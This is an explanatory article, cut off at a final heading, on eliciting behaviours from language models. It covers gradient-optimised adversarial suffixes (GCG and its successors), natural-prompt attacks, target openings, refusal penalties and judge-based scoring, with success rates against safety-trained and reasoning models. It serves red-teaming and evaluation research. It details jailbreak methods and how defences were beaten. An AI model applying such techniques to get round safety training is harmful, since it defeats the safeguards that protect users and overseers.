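# Gradient-optimised adversarial suffixes and natural prompts as ways to elicit language model behaviour

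## What it means to elicit a behaviour, and the two kinds of prompt

Behaviour elicitation is the search for an input that makes a language model, called the *target model*, produce a specified output or kind of output. Developers and outside researchers use it to test models, typically for conduct that the developer has tried to train out, such as help with a crime, invented facts or abuse of a user. Testers mostly use two kinds of input. The first is a string, usually one that looks like noise, that a search algorithm assembles using the model's gradients, the derivatives that indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. The second is a prompt in ordinary language. Both can make the same model produce the same sentence, but they differ in the resources needed to find them, who can find them and what a tester may conclude from them.

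### How a model comes to answer or refuse

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, commonly of 30,000 to 150,000 entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. Software then picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. If the software always picks the most likely token, the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Most chat services instead draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so answers vary between runs.

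The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, use the negative logarithm of this product as their *loss*, L(x) = −log p(y | x), where x is the input and y the target output. A lower loss means that the target output is more likely. For example, if y has three tokens and a prompt gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, then y has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of 1.02. If another prompt gives each token a probability of 0.01, y has a probability of one in a million and a loss of 13.8.

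Training on internet text alone produces a model that continues documents, follows instructions poorly and reproduces the abuse in its data. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe the usual remedies. Instruction tuning continues the training on tasks phrased as instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model towards outputs that human annotators prefer and away from those they reject. After this safety training, a model usually refuses harmful requests. It is far more likely to begin with "I can't help with that" than with an *affirmative opening* such as "Sure, here is". The affirmative opening still has some probability, and the tester looks for an input that raises it.

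Testers rarely control everything the model reads. A chat service inserts the user's message into a template, which puts the operator's instructions before it and a marker after it to start the model's turn. Testers can also write the start of the model's answer through some interfaces, or whenever they run the model themselves. The model continues from this text, which is called a *response prefix* or prefill. A *reasoning prefix* is text supplied in the same way, but in the written reasoning that many models produce before their final answer.

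### Elicitation as a search problem

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, state the simplest form of the problem as finding the input x that maximises p(y | x) for a given target output y. If y is "over the lazy dog", the prompt "The quick brown fox jumps" makes it very likely, and so does an instruction to repeat the phrase. Both solve the problem as stated, but the instruction shows only that the model can copy. When Li and colleagues trained models to write such prompts, some training runs settled mainly on repetition, and the researchers had to penalise strategies from earlier rounds to get anything else.

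Most behaviours can be worded in many ways. For these, the tester writes a description, and a *judge* (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether a response fits it. For example, one description in Li and colleagues pairs the question of why veins look blue with a popular wrong answer, that the blood in them lacks oxygen. A prompt succeeds if the target model's response supports that answer. The *attack success rate* is the share of test cases in which the tester elicited the behaviour, according to a stated scoring rule.

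*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that covers both versions. Let U be a function that scores any output, Z the set of prompts the test allows, and J(x) the average score of the outputs the model generates from prompt x. Elicitation means finding the x in Z with the highest J(x). If U is 1 for an exact match with y and 0 otherwise, J(x) is p(y | x). If U is 1 when the judge accepts the response and 0 otherwise, J(x) is the probability that the response satisfies the description.

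The two kinds of prompt correspond to two choices of Z. A suffix search allows any sequence of tokens of a given length. With 20 free positions and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^100 candidates, nearly all of them gibberish, so the search needs gradients or some other guide. A search for natural prompts restricts Z to text that a person could plausibly write. This set is far smaller and has no precise boundary.

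### How the two kinds of prompt differ

An *adversarial suffix* is a string that the tester appends to an unchanged request and optimises to change the model's response. The best-known way to find one is *GCG* (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It uses gradients to propose token swaps and exact evaluation to choose among them. Baker and colleagues still treated it as the standard baseline in July 2026. A *universal suffix* is one string optimised to work on many requests.

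A *natural prompt* is an input in ordinary language that a person could plausibly have written, even if a model wrote it. Testers write such prompts by hand, have a chat model revise them based on the target model's replies, or train an *investigator model*, a language model that writes prompts to elicit specified behaviours.

Computing gradients requires *white-box access* to the target model, which means having its weights. A natural prompt needs only *black-box access*, the ability to send inputs and read outputs, which any customer of a chat service has. A tester who lacks the weights can still optimise a suffix on an open model and try it on the target model. Success on a model not used in the optimisation is called *transfer*.

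Readability matters because a provider can screen for it. *Perplexity* measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and gibberish scores high. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) built a filter from counts of neighbouring token pairs in a trillion-token corpus, set to let through 99.9% of real text. It stopped ordinary GCG suffixes. The researchers then changed GCG to consider only swaps that would pass the filter, and its average success rate over ten open models fell only from 28% to 24%. A suffix can therefore be less conspicuous than its reputation suggests, although a string of individually common pairs still doesn't read like a sentence somebody would write.

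*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of compute, counting the arithmetic operations each method uses. In its set-up, each GCG step computes a gradient and evaluates 128 candidate strings on the target model, while each step of model-written revision takes one answer from the target model and one call to the model that rewrites the prompt. Each method had at most ten steps. To reach 50% success on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per prompt, revision 39 trillion and a set of stock templates 23 trillion. On the half-billion-parameter version, they needed 20, 15.5 and 8.2 trillion, so the gap depends heavily on the size of the target model. However, Boreiko and colleagues, using a different set-up, found that GCG succeeded more often than revision, at 28% against 13%.

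The remaining difference is who would type the prompt. An optimised suffix reaches a model only because someone searched for it or copied it. A customer with no hostile purpose might write a natural prompt. This difference is also a matter of degree, since an elaborate role-play scenario counts as natural language and very few customers will ever write one.

### Existence, feasibility and frequency

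Testers use elicitation to answer three questions: whether any input produces the behaviour (existence), whether a realistic attacker could find such an input (feasibility), and how often the behaviour appears in ordinary use (frequency). Carlini and colleagues studied existence. They set practical adversaries aside and looked for any input that worked, much as an engineer might study a self-driving car in worst-case conditions without believing that anyone would try to make it crash.

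Whether an attack is feasible depends on the attacker as much as on the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) therefore classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow from computer security the idea of a work factor, the effort an adversary needs to break a system. They argue that a defender can do well by making attacks take a lot of effort, even where it cannot make them impossible.

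Frequency needs a different kind of measurement. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled output shows the behaviour, and derive three quantities for a deployment of n queries:

- worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among the n queries;
- behaviour frequency, the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold;
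- aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of the n outputs shows the behaviour.

The aggregate risk from a set of queries can be much higher than the risk from the worst query. If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, the worst-query risk is only 0.01% and no query crosses a 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one query elicits the behaviour, is about 63%.

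Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests in plain wording, with no attack. When the software always picked the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A single refusal therefore doesn't show that the model will never give a harmful answer to the same prompt. These figures are not rates for everyday traffic, because all 313 requests were harmful and few users send the same request thousands of times.

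The question of how often a model shows a behaviour is close to the question of its *propensity*, which is how likely it is to show that behaviour over a stated distribution of inputs. *PropensityBench*, a benchmark for such tendencies, distinguishes propensity (what a model would do) from capability (what it can do).

A single experiment can answer one of these questions without answering the others. If a tester with the weights finds a suffix that raises the probability of a forbidden answer to 0.9, that establishes existence. Feasibility still depends on whether attackers have the weights or whether the suffix transfers. The result provides no evidence about frequency, since ordinary users do not type such strings. A plain question that a volunteer finds in an afternoon establishes both existence and feasibility, but it is evidence about frequency only to the extent that other people ask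 similar things. If a reviewer reads 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no instance, the rate in that traffic is probably below about three in 10,000, but a determined search might still succeed within an hour.

Failed searches need the most careful interpretation. Either no prompt elicits the behaviour, or the search method was too weak to find one that does. The early history of gradient methods includes a clear case of the second.

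### Gradient search before GCG

The methods began as ways to fool classifiers. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a neural network that sorted news articles by topic, changing a few characters at a time. They used the gradient of the loss with respect to the input characters to estimate the effect of every possible swap from one forward and one backward pass. Testing each swap directly would have taken a separate run of the network. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" in a report from Soweto moved the label from World to Science and Technology, with 95% confidence.

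In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues used a similar estimate to find one short string that worked on any input. Three words placed in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search needed white-box access, but the strings also worked on other models. The researchers noted that this is a security risk, because one person with the weights can find a string that anyone can then use.

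*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used gradient search to find out what a model had learned before anyone adapted it to a task. In one test, RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, classified film reviews by completing a template. A template that the researchers wrote by hand gave 85.2% accuracy, while one that the search found, which placed the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review, gave 91.4%. The researchers regarded prompting as a lower bound on a model's knowledge, because a bad prompt may fail to reveal an ability the model has. However, the search used labelled reviews, so the string itself may carry a little information about the task.

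Chat models with safety training were harder to attack. Carlini and colleagues tried two existing methods on Vicuna, an open chat model, allowing 30 adversarial tokens. ARCA, from *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023), produced the specified toxic text in at most 8% of cases, and GBDA did so in 1%. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the searches were weak, the researchers built test cases on the older model GPT-2 for which brute force had already found a solution, an input that produced a rare token. ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%.

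The failures on Vicuna were therefore poor evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues had also attacked models that accept images, where gradients can adjust pixels smoothly, and had succeeded every time. They conjectured that a better text search could also succeed against text-only models. GCG, which Carlini and Nasr helped develop, followed later in 2023. Zou and colleagues used it to make Vicuna produce 88 of 100 harmful target strings exactly. AutoPrompt's search elicited 25, and two other earlier methods, GBDA and PEZ, elicited none.

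## Choosing the output to aim for

Getting a model to produce an exact string is a good test of a search algorithm, but testers usually want to study a kind of behaviour. They have to turn that behaviour into a number that the search can raise or lower, and how they do this can matter as much as the search itself. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) changed only the output that GCG aimed for, and the success rate on one open model rose from 16% to 70%.

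### What each target measures and costs

Suppose a streaming service trains its chat model never to reveal how a film ends, and a tester looks for inputs that make it do so. The tester could aim for an exact string, such as "The gardener is the murderer." Scoring a candidate input then takes little compute, because a language model computes the probabilities of all the tokens in a known text in a single pass. Nobody needs to judge the result, either. But the model could give the ending away in thousands of other sentences, and the search would not count an input that produced one of them as a success. A low success rate may mean only that the tester picked a sentence this model would never write.

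An affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is how the film ends:", takes similarly little compute to score. The score measures whether the model begins to comply, but the target doesn't specify the rest of the reply.

A rubric, such as "the reply reveals the murderer", matches the tester's question most closely, though the judge can make errors. It also takes the most computation of any target, because the model has to write whole replies, often hundreds of tokens long, one token at a time, and the judge has to read them. Zhu and colleagues note that nobody can compute the exact probability of an acceptable reply, because there are too many such replies to add up their probabilities. Practical methods either estimate it from samples or replace it with an easier target, usually the affirmative opening.

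### Why the opening repeats the request

Zou and colleagues considered using the full text of a harmful answer as the target but rejected it for two reasons. Many other answers would also fulfil the request, and the model under test may be more likely to produce some of those. A full answer also ties the search to a single request, and they wanted a universal suffix. They instead chose an opening that agrees to the request and then restates it, which gives every request a target of the same form. They reasoned that once this opening is the most likely start to a reply, the model is likely to continue with the answer.

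A shorter target would be easier to reach. When Carlini and colleagues attacked models that accept images, fixing only the first token of the reply was often enough. With text, however, the search can reach a one-token target by finding a suffix that changes the subject. If the target is "Sure", a suffix that replaces the question with a request for a joke achieves a low loss, since "Sure" is a natural start to a reply that tells one, but the model doesn't reveal the film's ending. Restating the request in the target prevents this, because a reply that tells a joke wouldn't begin with "Sure, here is how the film ends".

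Zou and colleagues elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna this way. With later models, the opening of a reply has predicted the rest much less reliably.

### When the model agrees but doesn't answer

The probability of eliciting a behaviour with input x is a sum over all the ways the reply can begin:

P(behaviour | x) = Σ p(o | x) · P(behaviour | x, o),

where o runs over the possible openings. The affirmative target raises p(o | x) for one chosen opening and ignores the second factor. Suppose one suffix gives the opening a probability of 0.9, but the model reveals the ending in only 10% of the replies that start this way. Another suffix gives the opening a probability of 0.3, and the model reveals the ending in 60% of those replies. Through this opening, the second suffix elicits the behaviour twice as often (18% against 9%), but the search will keep the first.

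Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, report a GCG suffix that gave the opening a probability of more than 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, an open model from Google, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, list other forms of the same failure. The model may announce an answer and then apologise and decline, agree and then change the subject, or repeat the opening over and over without answering.

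To find out how common such replies are, Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with the standard opening on four models and labelled 800 replies by hand. Roughly 90% of the attempts failed on each model. Llama-2, the oldest of the four, mostly refused outright. Gemma-2 rarely refused, but nearly all its failed replies were either incomplete, ending soon after the opening, or unfaithful, meaning off the subject, vague or unrealistic. As the loss fell, outright refusals became rarer but the other failures became more common, so the failure rate stayed above 80%.

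The researchers then supplied the opening as a response prefix instead of searching for a suffix that produced it. Outright refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than with GCG. A better search for the same opening would therefore have raised the success rate only slightly.

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, found that in their attempts on Vicuna-13B, a high loss usually meant failure, but successes and failures overlapped widely at low loss. A tester can therefore use the loss to discard poor candidates but not to confirm good ones. Xie and colleagues proposed a different score, which compares how likely the model is to give a harmful reply with how likely it is to give a harmless one, relative to the same comparison in a reference model. The tester must still specify a harmful reply in advance.

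A suffix with a low loss can also fail to produce the opening itself, a problem that Zhou and colleagues call token shift. The loss combines all the tokens of the opening, so it can be low even when the first token is very unlikely, as long as the later ones are likely. Take an opening of ten tokens. With one suffix, the first token has a probability of 0.01 and the other nine have 0.99 each, for a loss of 4.7. With another suffix, all ten have a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 5.1. If the software always picks the most likely token, the second suffix produces the whole opening, while the first almost certainly produces something else from the first token on. The search would still choose the first, because its loss is lower. In a GCG run of 500 steps, Zhou and colleagues sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps and found that the one with the lowest loss was not the one with the highest success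 rate.

### Better openings and penalties for refusal

Zhu and colleagues kept the opening as the target but chose it separately for each model and request. They collected candidate openings from models without safety training and scored each one on how often the target model gave a complete and faithful answer after that opening, and on how likely the target model already was to write it. Longer openings tend to score better on the first measure and worse on the second, so the final choice weighs both.

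The standard opening is unnatural for some models. Llama-3 rarely begins a reply with "Sure" but often begins with "Here", and replacing "Sure, here" with "Here" alone lowered the loss and raised the success rate. The gain was largest when GCG optimised the whole prompt rather than just a suffix. In that setting, replacing the standard opening with a chosen one raised success on Llama-3 from 14% to 80%.

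Lengthening the suffix also helped more with the new targets. Doubling it from 20 to 40 tokens made almost no difference on Llama-3.1 with the standard opening (16.8% and 16.5%), but added roughly 9 to 15 percentage points on the three newer models with a single chosen opening.

Selecting openings takes a lot of computation because the target model has to complete each candidate 25 times and a judge model has to evaluate the results, but a tester can reuse the chosen openings in later attacks. The same judge model selected the openings and scored the attacks, which could have inflated the gain, but it persisted when three other judges scored the attacks.

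Zhou and colleagues kept the wording of the opening and added a penalty for refusing. Their method, DSN, gives more weight to the early tokens of the opening, to counter token shift, and lowers the probability of typical refusal phrases anywhere in the reply. Refusals are suitable targets for a penalty because they are short and predictable, while harmful answers vary with the request. In *ECHO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared DSN with ordinary GCG on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. DSN succeeded on 40% of requests against GCG's 30% on Llama-3.1-8B, 65% against 46% on Qwen2.5-7B, and 6% against 1% on Gemma-3-12B.

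Penalising refusal phrases does not prevent replies that agree to a request but provide no substance. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two stages. The first raises the probability of the opening and lowers that of refusals the model has given to similar inputs. Once the opening appears, the second lowers the probability of whatever the model currently writes after it, so that the search moves on to other continuations.

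The evidence for the first stage is stronger than for the second. GCG succeeded on 55% of requests with an older template, in which the model declares its own output harmful. A better rule for choosing token swaps raised this to 65%, and replacing the template with the first stage raised it to 100%. That last step both dropped the template and added the penalty, so the penalty may not account for the whole gain. Adding the second stage left the rate at 100% and cut the average number of iterations from 261 to 243. But an iteration of the second stage took 7.1 seconds, compared with 6.1 for the first, so adding it may not have saved any time.

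### Scoring whole replies

Geisler and colleagues aim directly at the rubric. They maximise J(x), the average score that a judge gives to the model's replies to input x. The difficulty is that a gradient cannot pass through the step in which software picks a token. They get round it with REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, which rests on the identity

∇J(x) = E[r(y) ∇ log p(y | x)],

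where r(y) is the judge's score for reply y and the average E runs over replies that the model generates. The method takes a few replies, subtracts from each score the mean score of the others and uses the difference as a weight. If two replies score 0.9 and 0.1, their weights are 0.8 and −0.8, so the search makes the first more likely and the second less likely. The affirmative target is the special case in which the only reply in the sample is the fixed opening, with a score of 1.

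At the start of a search, nearly every reply is a refusal, so the scores do not help guide the search. The researchers therefore always include the affirmative opening in the sample. They add a random reply, the greedy reply (produced by always picking the most likely token), and, once one exists, the most likely harmful reply the model has produced so far. On Llama 3 8B, adding the random reply did not improve on the usual 35% success rate. Adding the harmful reply raised the rate to 56%, and adding the greedy reply as well raised it to 73%.

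The table shows the results of keeping GCG and changing only the target. In the rows for Zhu and colleagues, the suffixes are 40 tokens long and each request has four chosen openings.

| Experiment | Target model | Standard opening | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, chosen openings | Llama-2 7B | 26.1% | 37.5% |
| | Llama-3 8B | 16.4% | 70.0% |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 16.5% | 61.0% |
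| | Gemma-2 9B | 9.5% | 53.3% |
| Geisler and colleagues, judge's score | Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| | Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| | Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

Only the two figures within a row are comparable, because the two groups used different requests, suffix lengths and judges. Even their results for the standard opening on Llama-3 differ by a factor of two.

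Geisler and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that reroutes the model's internal representations of harmful content. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests when it aimed for the standard opening and on 23% when it used the judge-based target. Their abstract gives a rise from 2% to 50%, but the 50% comes from an easier test, which covered only requests on which the attack had already worked against the undefended model and started the search from that model's harmful replies. Even going by the 23% figure, a tester who relied on the standard opening would have greatly overestimated the defence.

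A search that maximises a judge's score can find replies that the judge scores too highly. Geisler and colleagues used the judge from the benchmark HarmBench both to guide the search and to score the result, but they saw no systematic problem in a random sample of replies.

ECHO, the method of Wu and colleagues, makes small word-level edits to the request, sends each version to the target model and ranks the versions by how harmful the full reply is. It doesn't use a target opening or gradients. The researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to score the replies, using 29,744 examples graded by three larger models. Scores range from 0 to 1, so the search can detect slight improvements that a yes-or-no judge would miss. ECHO needs only black-box access, but it can require up to 1,000 queries for one request.

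Wu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of target directly. On 100 requests to Llama-2-7B, they changed only the score their search used to rank edits. Ranking by the probability of an affirmative opening gave a success rate of 8%, while ranking by the harmfulness of the full reply gave 59% in the same time per request. Random scores gave 1%.

The set-up favoured the full-reply score. The researchers had tuned the mix of edits to maximise that score, and the target they compared it with was the bare phrase "Sure, here is", without the restated request that Zou and colleagues had found important. The gap might be smaller in a fairer comparison, but it is in the same direction as the REINFORCE results. Errors by the scoring model do not seem to explain the gap. In a separate check of 200 ECHO replies from two other models, two people who had not seen the automatic scores rated 70.5% and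 72.5% of the replies successful, close to the 71% from HarmBench's judge.

### Models that reason before they answer

All these targets assume that the reply begins directly after the prompt. In a reasoning model, a chain of thought comes in between, and it can run to more than 1,000 tokens. If r is the reasoning and y the answer, then

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r),

where the sum runs over everything the model might write as reasoning. Changing the suffix changes both factors. A tester can fix one piece of reasoning and optimise the answer that follows it, but the resulting suffix may work only when the model happens to write that reasoning. Covering many possible chains of thought multiplies the cost.

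In *When LLMs Copy to Think*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted GCG to find a string that, when placed in a piece of code, would make a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model write a fixed text, such as an unwarranted refusal. The search took about six hours for a single case with one instruction and one fixed piece of reasoning. They estimated that it would take 80 days with 25 pieces of reasoning, and more than 8,000 days if the instruction varied too, so they ran neither. An ordinary suffix search should take somewhat less time, because their string had to work both in the code and in the reasoning, where the model copied it.

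Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* when they tested TARS, a method for training models to reason about the safety of a request. They considered it infeasible to optimise for the final answer, so they used GCG to target the usual "Sure, here is" opening at the point where the reasoning should start. They wanted the model to write a harmful answer in place of its reasoning.

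The replies showed three unusual patterns. In some, the model wrote a harmful answer where its reasoning should have been, closed the reasoning and then gave a safe final answer. In others, it wrote the opening and switched straight to a refusal. In the rest, the model never stopped reasoning but also never took up the harmful content. About 69% of replies still contained the marker that ends the reasoning. Of these, 93% were safe, compared with 84% of the replies without the marker, so about 90% of all replies were safe.

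For these figures, the judge scored only the text after the end marker if a reply contained one, so a harmful answer inside the reasoning followed by a safe one counted as a successful defence. This makes sense for a service that hides the reasoning from users, but not for one that shows it.

A failed attack of this kind shows that GCG, with the compute it had, did not produce a harmful final answer by forcing agreement at the start of the reasoning. If the forced text appeared and the final answer was still safe, the attack also shows that the model can recover from a bad start. It doesn't show that no suffix would produce a harmful final answer, because the search optimised only for the forced opening. Testers should report how often that opening appeared, because if it rarely did, the search may have been too weak. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more compute or a better target string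 could strengthen the attack, and they suggest targeting the first words of a chain of thought that leads to a harmful answer.

Methods that need no gradients can aim at the final answer directly. Kim and colleagues also used PAIR, in which a model revises the prompt, and showed that model only the final answers. Nearly all the replies then had properly closed reasoning, and 94% of those were safe.

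## Searching for a suffix with gradients

Once the tester has chosen a target, GCG searches for tokens that make it likely. It starts with a placeholder suffix, usually 20 exclamation marks, and changes one token at a time. At each step, Zou and colleagues used the gradient to shortlist promising swaps and ran the model on only 512 of them. Testing every possible swap to find the one that lowers the loss most would take 640,000 runs per step, given 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

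### One step of GCG

A language model represents each token as an *embedding*, a row of numbers in a table. Looking up a row has no gradient, because there is nothing between one row and the next. GCG, like HotFlip and AutoPrompt before it, replaces the look-up with a multiplication of the table by a *one-hot vector*, which has a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. This gives the same row, and the loss has a gradient with respect to the vector's entries.

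Let Gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i, and e(v) the embedding of token v. The one-hot gradient for v at position i is then

g(i, v) = Gᵢ · e(v),

and the predicted change in the loss from replacing the current token u with v is g(i, v) − g(i, u). A single backward pass through the model gives these values for every token at every position. Each step of GCG has five parts:

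1. Compute the loss of the current suffix and the gradient for every token at every position.
2. At each position, list the k tokens with the most negative gradient.
3. Draw a batch of B swaps at random. For each one, pick a position and then a token from that position's list, with equal chances throughout.
4. Run the model on each of the B new suffixes and compute its exact loss.
5. Keep the new suffix with the lowest exact loss, and start the next step from it.

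GCG uses the gradient only to choose which tokens go on each position's list. Every token on a list is equally likely to enter the batch, whatever its rank. GCG also does not use the gradient to compare positions. At each step, it moves to the best suffix in the new batch even if that suffix is worse than the current one, so the loss can rise.

GCG chooses between candidates by their exact losses, so the gradient doesn't have to be accurate as long as it puts enough useful tokens on the lists. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged.

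### Why the gradient can only guess

A gradient describes what happens to the loss when an embedding moves by a tiny amount. A swap is a jump from one token's embedding to another's, often a long way off, and the model never receives anything in between. Using the gradient to predict the result amounts to extending a straight line from the current point:

loss after swap = loss before + Gᵢ · (e(v) − e(u)) + error.

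The error is negligible for very short jumps, but for long ones it can be larger than the predicted change.

Suppose a tester wants a chat model to begin its answer to a question about train times with "Ahoy, captain". The current loss is 2.30, so the model gives this opening a probability of 0.10. The suffix has two tokens, both C, and the tester uses the gradient to choose two candidate replacements for each.

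| Swap | Position | Predicted change | Exact loss | Actual change | Probability of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.9 | 2.45 | +0.15 | 0.09 |
| B | 1 | −0.5 | 1.90 | −0.40 | 0.15 |
| D | 2 | −0.7 | 2.10 | −0.20 | 0.12 |
| E | 2 | −0.6 | 1.61 | −0.69 | 0.20 |

GCG picks E, which doubles the probability of the opening to 0.20. The gradient ranks A highest, so an algorithm that relied on the gradient alone would have chosen A and made the opening less likely. AutoPrompt also computes exact losses, but only for replacements at one position picked in advance. If it had picked position 1, it would have chosen B and raised the probability only to 0.15.

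After the swap, GCG has to compute the gradient again. B lowered the loss by 0.40 when the other token was C, but it might have no effect, or raise the loss, when the other token is E.

*Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurate the predictions are on real models by comparing the gradient's ranking of the listed tokens with their ranking by actual change in loss. The agreement between the two rankings, measured by a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none, was 0.044 over 640 samples. The gradient's order within the list is therefore almost no help in finding the best swap. The comparison covered only tokens already on the list, so the gradient may still be good at separating those from the rest of the vocabulary.

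Distance explains part of the problem. When the researchers added a penalty for tokens whose embeddings lie far from the current one, the coefficient rose to 0.285. Xu and colleagues describe a related flaw. The value g(i, v) depends on both the length of a jump and how well it lines up with the direction in which the loss falls, so a long jump in a poor direction can outrank a short one in a good direction. They designed the new swap rule in their TAO-Attack to correct this.

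*GlitchMiner* (2024), which presents a method for finding tokens that models mishandle, notes that GCG makes up for poor predictions by testing a large batch of swaps. In the original settings, the batch covers about a tenth of the listed swaps, so if only one were good, GCG would miss it about nine times out of ten. If 30 were good, the batch would include at least one about 95% of the time.

### What a run costs

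Zou and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps on a suffix of 20 tokens, with 256 candidate replacements for each token and batches of 512 swaps. Each step therefore had 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps, and a run required 500 gradient computations and 512 × 500 = 256,000 evaluations. The evaluations account for most of the compute.

Jia, Pang and colleagues (2025) report GCG's running time in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*. With batches of 256 and up to 1,000 steps, GCG took 38.3 hours to work through 50 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat on an A100, a data-centre processor, or about 46 minutes per request.

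Many of these evaluations are unnecessary. In *Faster-GCG*, Li and colleagues found that about 6% of them went to suffixes the search had already tried. They kept a record of past suffixes to avoid repeats, added the distance penalty, and drew tokens near the top of each list more often. With only 32,000 evaluations per request, an eighth of the usual number, their version succeeded on an average of 78.1% of requests across five open models released between July 2023 and February 2026. On the newest, Qwen3.5-4B, it succeeded on 88.7%, so gradient search also works on models more recent than those of 2023. A tester therefore can't judge how thorough a failed search was from the number of evaluations alone, because one version of the algorithm can achieve much more than another with the same number.

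### One suffix for many requests

To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues kept the same five parts but added up the losses over several requests, each with its own affirmative opening as the target. For the shortlist, the algorithm scales down any request's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no single request dominates, and adds the gradients together. It then keeps the swap with the lowest total loss.

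The search begins with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all those added so far. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than optimising for every request from the start. It also saves compute early on, because the algorithm has to evaluate each candidate swap on every request added so far. Once all 25 requests in their experiment had been added, a batch of 512 swaps took 12,800 evaluations.

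*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies a drawback of adding up losses. A request's loss never reaches zero, so it still contributes to the total after the suffix has started to work on that request. Suppose the model already answers one request, with a loss of 0.5, and refuses another, with a loss of 4.0. A swap that changes these losses to 0.2 and 4.2 lowers the total from 4.5 to 4.4, even though the first request needed no improvement and the second is now harder to solve.

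### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. In one test, the model had to produce 100 exact harmful strings, which averaged 16 tokens, and the optimised tokens made up the whole prompt. In another, each of 100 requests had its own suffix, and any reasonable attempt by the model to carry out the request counted as a success. In a third, they optimised one universal suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others. GCG and the three methods compared with it each optimised 20 tokens for 500 steps.

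| Target model | Method | Exact string | Separate suffix per request | Universal suffix, 25 training requests | Universal suffix, 100 held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |
| | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
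| | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PEZ and GBDA performed poorly throughout. Both optimise continuous stand-ins for tokens and can lose their gains when converting these back into real tokens. Jia and colleagues note that large language models magnify the difference between the stand-ins and real tokens.

GCG and AutoPrompt used the same batch size and list length, so the gap between them comes from GCG searching all positions at once. On Vicuna, the gap appears only when the target is an exact string. Getting Vicuna to comply with requests was too easy to distinguish the methods, and both universal suffixes succeeded 98% of the time. On Llama-2, GCG's universal suffix worked on 84% of held-out requests, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's.

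On Llama-2, a universal suffix worked on 84% of requests it wasn't optimised on, whereas suffixes optimised for a single request worked only 56% of the time. If GCG always found the best suffix, the separate suffixes would do at least as well at producing their targets. A likely explanation is that the separate searches got stuck on poor suffixes, while the universal search rarely had to start from scratch because it carried the suffix from one solved request over to the next.

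### Getting stuck, and starting from a better place

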